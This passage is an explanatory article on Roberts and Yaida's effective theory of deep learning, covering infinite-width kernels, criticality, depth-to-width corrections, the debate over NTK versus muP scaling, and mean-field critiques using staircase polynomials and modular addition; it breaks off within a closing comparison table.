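# Influence and criticisms of Daniel A. Roberts's physics approach to deep learning

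## What the effective theory of deep learning claims

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains artificial neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers know exactly how a network turns an input into an output, because they wrote the arithmetic. It is much harder to explain why the tuned network computes one function rather than another, and nobody can do it by reading the numbers one at a time. Physicists met a similar difficulty with gases and avoided it by describing pressure and temperature without following each molecule. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) applied the same strategy to neural networks, drawing on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin. They built an effective theory, a simplified description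 that keeps only the quantities that matter at a chosen scale and estimates the error of leaving out the rest.

Daniel A. Roberts studied black holes and quantum chaos before turning to deep learning. He earned his doctorate at MIT's Center for Theoretical Physics and was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He then did AI research at Facebook and later at Salesforce, which in 2019 bought Diffeo, a start-up he had co-founded. On his site, danintheory, Roberts writes that he now leads "Frontiers" at OpenAI and previously led a team on the foundations of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He describes his research on physics tools for AI as earlier work.

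### Why a physicist expected a simple theory

Roberts (2021) gives his reasons for optimism in the essay *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, which begins with the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem holds that all learning algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels, and 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) ways to sort them into two classes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If every sorting were equally likely, a learner could infer nothing from the labels of some images about the labels of the rest. Learning works because the sortings people care about have structure, such as the tendency of cats to have whiskers.

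On Roberts's account, physics avoids the same trap through sparsity. A useful theory predicts the results of far more experiments than it has parameters. If a system has N parts and every group of them can interact with its own strength, the theory has about 2ᴺ parameters, and measuring them would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform. If only groups of up to k parts interact, the number of parameters falls to about Nᵏ. If only neighbours interact, it is proportional to N. If the same law also applies everywhere, only a handful of parameters remain, however large N is.

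Roberts makes the same count for a neural network. A complete statistical description of its outputs on D different inputs could in principle take about 2ᴰ numbers. For an infinitely wide network, about D² are enough, and the first correction for finite width raises this to about D⁴. This simplifies the description of the network, but doesn't establish that the description matches whatever structure makes cats recognisable. Roberts suggests that physicists might find this link if they look.

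### Infinitely wide networks

The network that Roberts and Yaida analyse in most detail is the multilayer perceptron, in which neurons sit in layers and each neuron receives a signal from every neuron in the layer before. Neuron i in a given layer computes

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ σ(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the neurons j of the previous layer. The W's are weights, the b's are biases, and σ is a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The quantity z is the neuron's preactivation. The number of neurons in a layer is the width n, and the number of layers is the depth L.

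Before training, Roberts and Yaida initialize the network by drawing every weight at random from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance C/n, where C is a constant. Dividing by n stops the sum of n terms from growing as the layer widens. They also divide the weights' learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, by n. A rule for how initial weights and learning rates scale with width is called a parametrization. Theirs is the NTK parametrization, whose suitability other theorists dispute.

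The theory starts at infinite width because the preactivations there are Gaussian. In the first layer, each preactivation is a sum of Gaussian weights times fixed inputs, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. If the first-layer signals are held fixed and the biases are zero, the second-layer preactivations are also Gaussian, with a variance equal to C times the average of σ(z)² over the n neurons below. But that average depends on the random draw of the first-layer weights, so the second layer's distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not itself Gaussian. As n grows, the average converges to a fixed value by the law of large numbers. At infinite width the mixture becomes a single Gaussian, and the neurons within a layer become independent of one another. Radford Neal described this limit in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, and several groups later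 extended it to deep networks.

Training requires one more object, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This is a function of two inputs that says how a training step on one changes the network's output on the other:

H(x, x′) = Σ λ · ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

The sum runs over all the parameters θ (weights and biases), each with its own relative learning rate λ. After one small step of gradient descent, the output f(x) changes by −η Σ H(x, x′) ε(x′), where η is the overall learning rate, x′ ranges over the training examples, and ε(x′) is the network's error on x′. If H(x, x′) is large, correcting a mistake on x′ changes the prediction on x a lot, and if it is zero, the network learns nothing about x from x′.

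In an ordinary network H differs from one random draw to the next and drifts as the parameters move. At infinite width it does neither. The output then depends on the parameters in a straight-line fashion, with slopes ∂f/∂θ that keep their initial values, and training reduces to linear regression. The slopes serve as the features, random and fixed before any data arrives, and learning only decides how much weight each one gets. The trained network has an explicit formula:

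f*(x) = f₀(x) + Σ H(x, x₁) H⁻¹(x₁, x₂) [y(x₂) − f₀(x₂)],

with f₀ the output at initialization, y the correct answers, H⁻¹ the inverse of the kernel's matrix on the training set, and x₁ and x₂ running over the training inputs. Many small steps of gradient descent lead to this answer, and so does one large step of Newton's method.

Roberts and Yaida treat the infinite-width limit as a starting point but a poor model of real networks. They calculate how the last hidden layer changes after a training step, and find that the mean and variance of the change shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the network's width. At infinite width, the hidden layers therefore keep their initial random representations. Real networks change their representations during training, which is called feature learning, and the result of training also depends on the algorithm used.

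### Criticality

Depth causes a separate problem that appears even at infinite width. In a ReLU network without biases, the activation sets negative values to zero, so for a symmetric distribution the average of σ(z)² is half the average of z². The next layer's weights, with variance C/n, multiply this by C. If C = 2, the two factors cancel and the signal's average square stays the same through any number of layers. If C = 1, it halves at every layer, and after 20 layers about one millionth is left (2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095). If C = 4, it doubles at every layer and grows about a millionfold over the same depth.

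Roberts and Yaida call the balanced setting criticality, after the physics of a magnet held at the exact temperature between its two phases. Their full condition requires both a steady signal and a difference between nearby inputs that neither explodes nor dies away exponentially. If the difference died away, the network could not tell the inputs apart. For ReLU, both requirements give C = 2, which recovers Kaiming initialization, a recipe practitioners already knew worked. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve through the origin, they give C = 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that misses the origin, has no solution because its biases would need a negative variance, and Roberts and Yaida advise against using it.

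### Corrections in the ratio of depth to width

At finite width n, the average that sets each layer's variance varies slightly from one random seed to another, with a variance of order 1/n. At criticality, the layers neither damp this variation nor amplify it exponentially. Each layer passes on the variation it received and adds its own, so the total after L layers is of order L/n. The book expands its results in this small depth-to-width ratio. This is a perturbative expansion, which starts from a solvable case (infinite width) and adds a series of ever smaller corrections, cut off after a few terms.

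A deep linear network, which has no activation function, shows the arithmetic most cleanly. Roberts and Yaida work out how far the squared preactivations of two neurons in the same layer rise and fall together across random initializations. At infinite width the neurons are independent and the answer is zero. At finite width and at criticality, each layer after the first contributes a factor of 1 + 2/n. Measured against the square of the signal's average size, the covariance in the last layer is

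(1 + 2/n)ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 = 2(L − 1)/n + terms of order (L/n)².

The first term on the right is the leading correction, and the truncated theory neglects all the later terms. For ReLU, the leading coefficient is 5 instead of 2, and on a single input the same compounding applies with 1 + 5/n. The results below are for two ten-layer networks, one with 100 neurons per layer and one with 1,000.

| Network | L/n | Leading correction | Full value | Neglected |
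|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, L = 10, n = 100 | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| Linear, L = 10, n = 1000 | 0.01 | 0.0180 | 0.0181 | 0.0001 |
| ReLU, L = 10, n = 100 | 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.551 | 0.101 |
| ReLU, L = 10, n = 1000 | 0.01 | 0.0450 | 0.0459 | 0.0009 |

Making the network ten times wider cuts the correction to a tenth and the neglected part to about a hundredth, as expected for an expansion in L/n. The error also depends on the activation function. At L/n = 0.1, the leading term misses about 8 percent of the full value in the linear network and 18 percent in the ReLU network, so a ratio that looks safely small may be less safe for ReLU, the most widely used activation function. For tanh, the coefficient is only 2/3. The expansion stops being useful when depth equals width. For a linear network with L = n = 100, the leading term is 1.98 and the full value is 6.10.

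The same numbers imply that the average squared signal in the last hidden layer varies across random initializations, with a standard deviation of about 44 percent of its mean in the narrower linear network and about 13 percent in the wider one.

The NTK follows the same pattern. It is identical for every random draw in the first layer, has a variance of order 1/n in the second, and varies more in deeper layers. Two networks that differ only in their random seed therefore respond differently to the same training example. Finite width also lets the NTK change during training, so that the features adapt to the data, and this effect also grows with L/n. Finer statistical details enter later in the series. The part of the correlation among three pairs of signals that pairs and quadruples do not already account for starts at order (L/n)². This ordering justifies stopping after the first correction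 when L/n is small.

### The trained network and the best ratio

These are mostly statements about networks before training, and the harder part of the book carries them through to the end of it. Write the trained output as a Taylor series around the initial parameters, that is, as a sum of terms with ever higher derivatives of f. In general one would need infinitely many. At infinite width the first derivative suffices, and at order 1/n the first three do. The training process also becomes solvable, and the result is a closed formula, which Yaida, in *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a set of 2021 lecture slides, reproduces in full. Schematically it reads:

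trained output = kernel regression + terms in (initial error)² + terms in (initial error)³ + terms of order 1/n².

The regression part has the same form as before, but it uses the particular network's own kernel, including its random variation. The squared terms contain the rate at which the kernel changes during training, and the cubed terms contain the rate at which that rate changes. Both sets of terms vanish on the training examples, which the network fits exactly, so they affect only its predictions on new inputs. Their coefficients depend on the learning algorithm, so two training methods that agree at infinite width can now give different predictions. Yaida describes the difference as one between "a linear model with random features" and a cubic model whose features evolve. The formula describes how a trained network's features depend on its data, which interested some interpretability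 researchers, who try to work out what such networks compute.

Feature learning and seed-to-seed variation both grow with L/n. When L/n is near zero, even a network with many layers behaves like a shallow one, and its features stay at their random values. When L/n is large, signals explode under some seeds and fade under others, even with critical weights, and training fails. Roberts and Yaida conclude that an optimal ratio lies in between, and they estimate it with tools from information theory. The ratio differs between activation functions, as expected from coefficients as far apart as 5 and 2/3, and it also depends on the architecture. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, shift the optimum towards deeper networks and extend the range of depths that the truncated theory can describe.

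Roberts and Yaida consider this trade-off lucky for theorists because networks work best when L/n is small but not zero, and the first correction is both accurate and interesting in that range. They also say that most networks in practical use have reasonably small ratios. The claim about where networks work best relies on the theory's own account of what goes wrong outside that range. It is also hard to check from the book alone, which has no experimental plots. The preface explains that they kept their experimental confirmations "to the privacy of our own computerized notebooks". They say they verified every formula and invite readers to do the same. That is reasonable for the statistics of untrained networks, since anyone can initialize a few thousand small networks and measure them. Readers would find it much harder to verify whether the first correction captures most of what a large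 trained network has learned.

The book's scope is narrower than its title suggests. A large part of it concerns multilayer perceptrons, which Roberts and Yaida say they chose for teaching purposes and not because of any technical obstacle. They expect their principles to hold for any architecture that stacks many layers of similar components. For convolutional networks, which reuse the same small set of weights across an image, they give the layer equation that would replace the perceptron's. An appendix works through perceptrons with residual connections and explains how one could extend the method to residual convolutional networks and to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They leave the detailed calculations for those architectures to others.

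## The dispute over parametrization and the depth-to-width ratio

The book's expansion assumes the NTK parametrization. In October 2022, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected sharply that the book's results came from a poor choice of scaling. The commenter was replying to a post by the user jylin04, who warmly recommended the book and thought it could help with interpretability and with forecasting AI progress. Roberts answered, the commenter pressed the point, and Roberts and Yaida then wrote a joint reply.

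The commenter's argument has four steps:

1. The book's results hold for networks trained in the NTK parametrization.
2. In that parametrization, a very wide network of fixed depth stops learning features. Under other parametrizations it keeps learning them, so the fault lies with the scaling rule and not with width.
3. Extra neurons ought to improve a network. If they make it worse, someone has probably set it up badly. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), as the commenter recalled, infinitely wide networks train better than finite ones.
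4. The book's law about depth and width therefore measures how much a bad scaling rule costs as a network widens. It is weak evidence about neural networks in general, and a poor starting point for taking one apart.

Roberts accepted the first step and, for networks of fixed depth, the second. That part is still standard. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025), for example, makes the same contrast between the NTK parametrization and μP. The disagreement is over the last two steps and depends on how far individual neurons move during training.

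### Why one scaling freezes the features

Take a network with a single hidden layer of N neurons, and write its output as

f(x) = N⁻ᵃ Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where the v's and w's start as random numbers of order one, meaning that their size does not depend on N. To fit the data, training must change the output by an amount of order one. Suppose every neuron shifts by δ in the direction that helps. The output then changes by about N⁻ᵃ × N × δ, and setting this equal to one gives

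δ ≈ Nᵃ⁻¹.

The NTK parametrization has a = 1/2, so each neuron moves by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 with 10,000 neurons and 0.001 with a million. These small shifts add up to the right answer, but each neuron still responds to nearly the same random pattern as before. Mean-field theory uses a = 1, so each neuron moves by an amount of order one regardless of how many there are, and the features change even at infinite width.

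Setting a = 1/2 keeps the untrained network's output at order one, as the book's rule for initial weights does. With a = 1, the initial output is close to zero, and the learning rate must grow in proportion to N to make up for the smaller gradients.

The same estimate explains why the book's method works for one scaling but not the other. If the change in the output is expanded in powers of δ, the k-th term is at most about N⁻ᵃ × N × δᵏ, which equals N to the power (k − 1)(a − 1). For a = 1/2 and 10,000 neurons, the first three terms are at most about 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, so a theorist can drop all but the first few. For a = 1, every term can be of order one, so the later terms can't safely be dropped. Physicists call the first case weakly coupled and the second strongly coupled.

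In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the a = 1 behaviour to deep networks with a parametrization called μP. They derived it by tracking how weights become correlated during training, according to Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* (2021). *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) gives a derivation that is easier to follow, using the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Features evolve properly at any width if each weight matrix, and each update to it, has a spectral norm of about √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of neurons on its input and output sides.

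The target update size for a weight matrix between two hidden layers of n neurons is 1. In the NTK parametrization, a training step large enough to change the network's output by order one updates this matrix by only about 1/√n. μP raises the update to order one by shrinking the initial output weights and increasing the hidden layers' learning rates.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

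Much of μP's appeal is that engineers can tune hyperparameters on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights, must be chosen before training, usually by trial and error, and each trial at full size may be very expensive. If the scaling rule is wrong, the best learning rate drifts as the network widens, so a value that works on a small model may ruin a large one. Under μP, a training step changes each layer by a similar amount at every width, so the best settings stay roughly the same. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives this reuse of settings as the method's aim.

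Yang and a larger group tested this in 2022. They tuned a model of 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The resulting model beat BERT-large's published scores, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

The commenter saw this as an advantage of μP. Roberts replied that anyone who understands either parametrization can work out how to scale its hyperparameters, and later experiments partly support him. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, a 2024 conference paper, compared the standard, NTK, μP and mean-field parametrizations across three families of optimizers. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper shows that the same base learning rate works under the standard parametrization as the width grows by a factor of 128. That result used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient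 separately for each parameter. It also relied on an assumption of "full alignment", which is close to the assumption above that all neurons shift in the direction that helps. So transfer across width is possible without μP if the learning rates follow a suitable rule.

### Letting depth grow with width

Roberts called it a common misconception that only μP allows features to change. He pointed out that features change under either scaling at finite width. The commenter had never doubted this, and asked why anyone would want a scaling in which features change less and less as the network widens.

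The stronger reply is that if depth grows in proportion to width, the ratio L/n stays constant, and so does the amount of feature learning, however wide the network becomes. Yaida's *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (2022), published days after the exchange began, shows that the two parametrizations are the ends of a continuous family.

Yaida starts from two of the book's requirements, that the hidden layers be critical and that every layer contribute equally to learning. These determine how the initial weights and learning rates scale with the width n, except that the last layer's initial output need not be of order one. This leaves a free parameter s between 0 and 1. Compared with the NTK parametrization, Yaida divides the last layer's initial variance and layer-specific learning rates by nˢ and multiplies the global learning rate by nˢ. As a result, the last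 layer's overall learning rate is unchanged and the hidden layers learn nˢ times faster.

Setting s = 0 gives the NTK parametrization and s = 1 gives μP. In terms of the one-layer example, a = (1 + s)/2. The amount of feature learning depends on

γ = L/n¹⁻ˢ,

which is the depth multiplied by the square of the distance δ that each neuron moves. Yaida then asks what happens as networks grow without limit.

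| Scaling | How the network grows | γ | Features | Perturbative expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any s below 1 | Wider, at fixed depth | Shrinks to 0 | Frozen | Reduces to linear regression |
| s = 0 (NTK) | Depth in proportion to n | Constant | Change | Works if γ is small |
| s between 0 and 1 | Depth in proportion to n¹⁻ˢ | Constant | Change | Works if γ is small |
| s = 1 (μP) | Wider, at fixed depth | Order one | Change | Fails |

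When a network's width quadruples, its depth must therefore quadruple at s = 0 and double at s = 1/2, but can stay the same at s = 1. The family had already appeared as the "uniform parametrization" in an appendix to Yang's 2021 paper with Hu. Yaida says in an addendum that Yang pointed this out to him. The overlap does not undermine Yaida's main point that every member of the family can learn features in very large networks if depth grows at the right rate.

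This answers the second step of the objection as a general claim about NTK scaling, but it makes the number of weights grow faster with width. A plain network has roughly L × n² weights, so doubling the width multiplies that number by eight at s = 0 and by four at s = 1. Someone who wants a wider network without a deeper one still has good reason to prefer μP.

Roberts also argued against switching to μP because it is strongly coupled, which makes the book's tools fail, including the closed formula for a trained network. He joked that for a safety researcher, using μP would be "shooting yourself in the foot". This is a fair reason to study the NTK parametrization first, but a weak reason to train networks with it, since companies choose a scaling for performance and safety researchers have to study whatever the companies build. Strongly coupled networks can also be analysed with mean-field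 methods, as in the work by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan that Yaida cites.

### Whether the ratio is small in practice

The commenter responded that the expansion would need too many terms to be practical far from the infinite-width limit, and that the theory becomes accurate near the limit only because the network has nearly stopped learning features. In a joint reply, Roberts and Yaida said that working networks fall in a useful range between these extremes. They estimated that depth-to-width ratios are typically about 0.01 and at most 0.1, for networks from simple perceptrons to GPT-3.

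GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a good test case. It had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n was 1/128, or about 0.008. For a plain ReLU perceptron of that shape at criticality, the leading correction to the signal statistics is 0.0387 and the full correction is 0.0394, so the first term alone misses about 2 percent of the correction. On this measure, the commenter was wrong to expect infeasibly many terms. It is less clear whether so small a correction can account for the features that real networks learn.

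The calculation assumes NTK scaling, though, and the result in Yaida's formula depends heavily on that assumption. For GPT-3's shape, γ is 0.008 at s = 0, 0.87 at s = 1/2, and 96 at s = 1. A small L/n therefore supports the truncated theory only if training also used a parametrization close to NTK.

The joint reply also disputed the idea that more parameters should always help, because seed-to-seed variation makes very deep networks hard to train under both μP and NTK scaling. This point about depth is sound, but the commenter had complained about width. The book's theory implies that, at fixed depth, widening a network beyond its optimal shape reduces useful feature learning. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* notes that, among networks that learn features, wider ones tend to perform better, and that the NTK parametrization does not capture this.

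Roberts and Yaida also took the small depth-to-width ratios of successful networks as indirect evidence that the optimal ratio lies where their expansion works. Engineers, however, have other reasons to build wide networks, including speed. A computer can process the neurons within a layer in parallel but must process the layers in sequence, so a wide network often runs faster than a deep one with the same number of weights. GPT-3's shape may therefore reflect hardware as much as any balance between feature learning and random variation.

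### From perceptrons to transformers

GPT-3 is a transformer with residual connections, and its depth-to-width ratio depends on how one counts depth. Each of its 96 layers contains two blocks, one for attention (which moves information between words) and one that resembles a small perceptron. Counting blocks instead of layers doubles the ratio to about 0.016.

Residual connections matter more than this factor of two. A linear network makes the effect easy to calculate. Let each layer keep most of its input and add a random linear transformation of it, so that the new part supplies a fraction C of the signal's variance and the old part supplies the remaining 1 − C. The average squared signal then stays constant, and its relative variance across random seeds grows by about

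(4C − 2C²)/n

per layer. Setting C = 1 removes the residual connection and gives back the 2/n of the plain linear network. If C is 0.1, the coefficient falls from 2 to 0.38. The total still grows in proportion to L/n, but a network can be about five times deeper before it varies as much. This agrees with the result in the book's appendix that residual connections favour deeper networks.

If C shrinks as the network gets deeper, with C = 1/L, the total variance over all layers is about 4/n at any depth and no longer depends on L/n. For a network of GPT-3's depth and width, the variance would be about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 without residual connections. Depth-μP, an extension of μP to deep residual networks, uses this kind of scaling. It divides each block's contribution by √L, which makes the variance of that contribution proportional to 1/L. Innocenti (2025), in *Infinite Widths (& Depths)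 Part III*, reports that Depth-μP allowed the first stable training of networks with more than 100 layers under predictive coding, an alternative learning algorithm in which each layer learns from local signals.

So the ratio applies to residual networks only when combined with the strength of each block. Two networks with the same ratio, L/n = 0.008, can have corrections that differ by a factor of about 50. The linear example also leaves out attention and the normalization steps that repeatedly reset the size of a transformer's signals. Yaida's calculations cover only plain perceptrons trained by gradient descent, so they don't address these omissions.

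### How engineers scale large models

In his first reply to the commenter, Roberts argued that even if another scaling works better, the NTK parametrization is "(close to what is) commonly used in practice", so a theory of it describes real networks. He added that μP would deserve study, especially if it became dominant. This part of his defence depends on what engineers commonly use, which can change.

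Even in 2022, Yaida was more guarded, writing that practitioners follow neither the NTK parametrization nor μP systematically, and that most use the standard parametrization, which gives every parameter the same learning rate. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) still describes the standard parametrization as the dominant practice for large models, citing the open language model OLMo as an example. Engineers start from Kaiming initialization and retune a single learning rate at each model size.

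Roberts was therefore right about the initial weights, which scale with width as they do in the book. But for gradient descent, the book divides the hidden weights' learning rate by the width, n, and the 2025 paper found that the best rate in practice falls more slowly than 1/n. This was true both for perceptrons that classify handwritten digits and for GPT-style language models, although infinite-width theory had predicted instability at such rates. In the perceptrons, the best learning rate thus grows relative to the book's as the networks widen. The comparison is less direct for language models, because their developers usually train them with Adam, which changes how the size of a step depends on width.

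Some companies may have switched entirely to μP. Innocenti says that many frontier laboratories use it, including OpenAI, xAI and Apple. If he is right about OpenAI, Roberts now works at a company that trains models in the strongly coupled regime, where his book's expansion fails. Innocenti's claim is compatible with the finding that standard parametrization dominates, because that finding relies on an open model whose developers publish their training recipe. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 rarely publish theirs, so outsiders cannot tell which scaling those models use.

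## Whether small corrections can explain what trained networks learn

The book's first correction is easy to calculate for a network of GPT-3's shape because it is so small. Its small size also raises a deeper objection, which would apply even if every engineer used the book's scaling. The expansion starts from a network whose features never change. If training takes a real network far from that starting point, a series of small corrections may never describe the trained network, no matter how many terms a theorist includes.

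Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan make this objection in *Mean field sequence* (2026), in the first of a series of posts on interpretability. They work at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly called PIBBSS. They argue that corrections help only where the infinite-width kernel already performs well. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, is such a case because some mixture of clustering and linear regression can solve it. Their examples of failure are modular addition and a family of "ladder" polynomials.

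They don't derive the claim about corrections, but a rough argument supports it. Roberts and Yaida find that the finite-width part of a trained network's prediction is about L/n times the size of the infinite-width part. If L/n is 0.01, the correction can fix an error of around one percent. To fix an error of fifty percent, it would have to be about fifty times larger, and the terms the theory neglects would probably be large too.

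Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) write in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that if a linear equation described every trained transformer, transformers would be equivalent to linear models. But researchers have studied linear models extensively and never got them to perform as well as transformers. Ringel and colleagues still value the infinite-width kernel as a description of a weaker kind of learning. It helps to explain why networks with more parameters than data work at all, and why some architectures suit some tasks.

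### Ladder polynomials

The ladder polynomials come from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, who call them staircases. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random. The target depends on only four of them, and the learner isn't told which:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

A network can learn this staircase by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), here with a fresh example at each training step. At the start, the gradient points clearly towards z₁, because z₁ appears in the target on its own. Once the network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on for the later inputs. The number of training steps needed grows in proportion to d. If the target is z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, the network has no simpler term to learn first. The gradient's correlation with the right inputs is then only about d^(−3/2), and the network needs about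 d³ steps.

A kernel method does not benefit from the lower steps. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that any fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to learn a polynomial of degree four, whatever its structure. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million examples, compared with about 100 for the network. Vaintrob and Greenspan are therefore right about the gap, but their word "exponential" applies only to growth with the staircase's height. At a fixed height, the number of examples a kernel needs grows as a power of d.

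The proofs apply only to fixed kernels, whereas the kernel in the book's corrected theory changes during training, so they don't rule out a useful correction. The four terms of the staircase contribute equally to the target's variance, and with about d examples a fixed kernel can learn at most the first. The corrections would therefore have to account for the other three quarters of the variance.

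Staircases are also hard to analyse with mean-field theory. Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that the network must find at once. They conjecture that training takes about dᵏ⁻¹ steps when the leap k is at least 2. The mean-field approximation breaks down in training runs much longer than d steps, so they analysed finite networks directly. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, under several restrictions on the target and the training method. In one simulation with d = 100, a network of only 300 neurons learned the four terms of a degree-14 polynomial one after another, with long plateaus in between.

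### Modular addition

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a clock with P = 12 hours, 7 + 8 gives 3. The network receives two numbers, n and m, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by P. Researchers like this task because it produces grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, starts getting new ones right.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) show in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* why a kernel does badly here. The paper's network has one hidden layer and an activation function that squares its input. At infinite width, the kernel depends only on which numbers two sums have in common. An example of 3 + 5 therefore affects the prediction for 3 + 9, but the kernel treats 4 + 4 like any other sum that shares no number with 3 + 5, even though the answer is the same. It therefore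 needs about P² examples, which is the entire addition table. Making the network narrower doesn't change this before training, because random initial weights favour no number over another, so only corrections that depend on the training data could help.

Trained networks learn a better method that uses waves. Suppose a neuron's weights follow the waves cos(2πkn/P) and cos(2πkm/P) for some whole number k. Squaring the sum of these waves produces a product of cosines, which the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) turns into a wave in n + m. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the neurons' outputs then combine to determine the answer by a kind of majority vote.

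Rubin and colleagues derive the waves from mean-field theory. They consider gradient descent with added noise and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), run until it reaches equilibrium. Such training picks networks with the same probabilities as Bayesian inference. Under mean-field scaling each neuron responds only to the average effect of the others, so the problem reduces to the strength Φ of one wave in one neuron's weights. If the wave is equally strong for both inputs, the probability of Φ is proportional to e^(−S), with

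S = P × (Φ − u a² Φ² + c Φ³).

Here a, which starts near 1, is the fraction of the target that the network has yet to learn, and u grows as the noise falls. The constant c comes from an extra penalty on large weights that Rubin and colleagues added to simplify the calculation.

When the noise is high, S is lowest at Φ = 0 and the neurons carry no waves. As the noise falls, a second minimum at a much larger Φ drops to the level of the first, and some neurons jump to it. This is a first-order phase transition, like the appearance of droplets in a vapour. For P = 401, Rubin and colleagues calculate that neurons start to jump when the noise variance reaches about 0.227, and that the wave state dominates below about 0.175. Between these two values, the network's error falls by 30 percent.

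This transition shows how adding more terms to a series can fail. Before the transition, the chance of finding a neuron in the wave state is about e^(−PΔ), where PΔ is the difference in S between the two low points. As P grows, this chance shrinks faster than any power of 1/P, so no term in a series in powers of 1/P around Φ = 0 can represent it. The book expands in L/n and uses a different scaling, so this does not prove that its series fails on modular addition.

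The paper by Rubin and colleagues supports less than Vaintrob and Greenspan claim. They describe the theory as verified "to extremely high precision" and credit it with predicting how much of the addition table a network needs before it generalises. The paper's calculation for modular addition uses the whole table, so there are no unseen sums, and the transition comes from changing the noise. The curves are numerical solutions of the theory's own equations. Rubin and colleagues say that these solutions agree with the cosine-shaped weights in the experiments in Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Gromov's network also divided its output by the width, as in mean-field theory, and it grokked under plain gradient descent.

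In the paper's main text, the trained networks learn a different target, a linear function plus a small cubic term. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size, starting with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they scaled up all three numbers, the distribution of weights moved closer to the prediction, with the largest errors near the transition. The networks learned the cubic term from 3,000 examples, whereas the kernel would need about 500,000. This is good evidence that mean-field theory can predict feature learning in detail, though this target is easier to analyse than the ones that interest interpretability researchers.

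The kernel may still describe the start of training. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that smaller initial weights can shorten or eliminate the delay before a two-layer network generalises on modular addition. Smaller initial weights push a network towards feature learning, so the memorising phase seems to be the part that a theory with barely changing features would describe.

### Evidence on the kernel's side

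In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) questions whether frozen features explain the weak results of infinite-width kernels. Sernau argues that an infinitely wide network has so many frozen features that training can select useful ones instead of creating them. In Sernau's experiments, kernels did worse than finite networks even when the finite networks could not learn features either, so frozen features could not explain the whole gap. Sernau attributed the gap partly to plain gradient descent and closed it with an infinite-width model that used a training rule like Adam's.

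This is a problem for the view that missing feature learning explains every failure of the kernel. It helps the book less, because the book's formula for the trained network assumes gradient descent. A network may also contain the right features and still need far too many examples to find them, which is why a fixed kernel fails on the staircase.

*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) found that corrections make the theory's kernel statistics match randomly sampled, untrained networks more closely. An improvement on networks trained on MNIST would be more impressive, but it would not answer Vaintrob and Greenspan's criticism, because they expect corrections to work on MNIST. A more informative test would use a task on which the uncorrected kernel fails.

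Vaintrob and Greenspan also concede that no real model is in either infinite-width regime. The theorems for both regimes require a width that is enormous compared with the amount of training data. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) criticizes both NTK and mean-field theories on the same grounds, and lists GPT-3 among the networks of modest width. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), when the width is comparable to the number of training examples, the kernels behave like random matrices and can differ a lot from their infinite-width versions under either scaling. Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with only thousands of neurons per layer. Vaintrob and Greenspan therefore compare individual mechanisms with each limit, and regard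 MNIST as roughly kernel-like and the circuits for modular addition as mean-field.

### Four programmes compared

The book is one of several attempts at a general theory of deep learning, and the attempts differ most in where they start.

| Programme | Starting point | What it predicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book | Infinitely wide network with frozen features | Outputs and seed-to-seed variation, with corrections in L/n | Large changes in features |
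| Mean-field theory | Infinitely wide network with changing features | How features and outputs evolve, with corrections in 1/n | Simple formulas, in most cases |
| Singular learning theory | Bayesian learner with many examples | When a learner switches to a more complex solution | The route that gradient descent takes |
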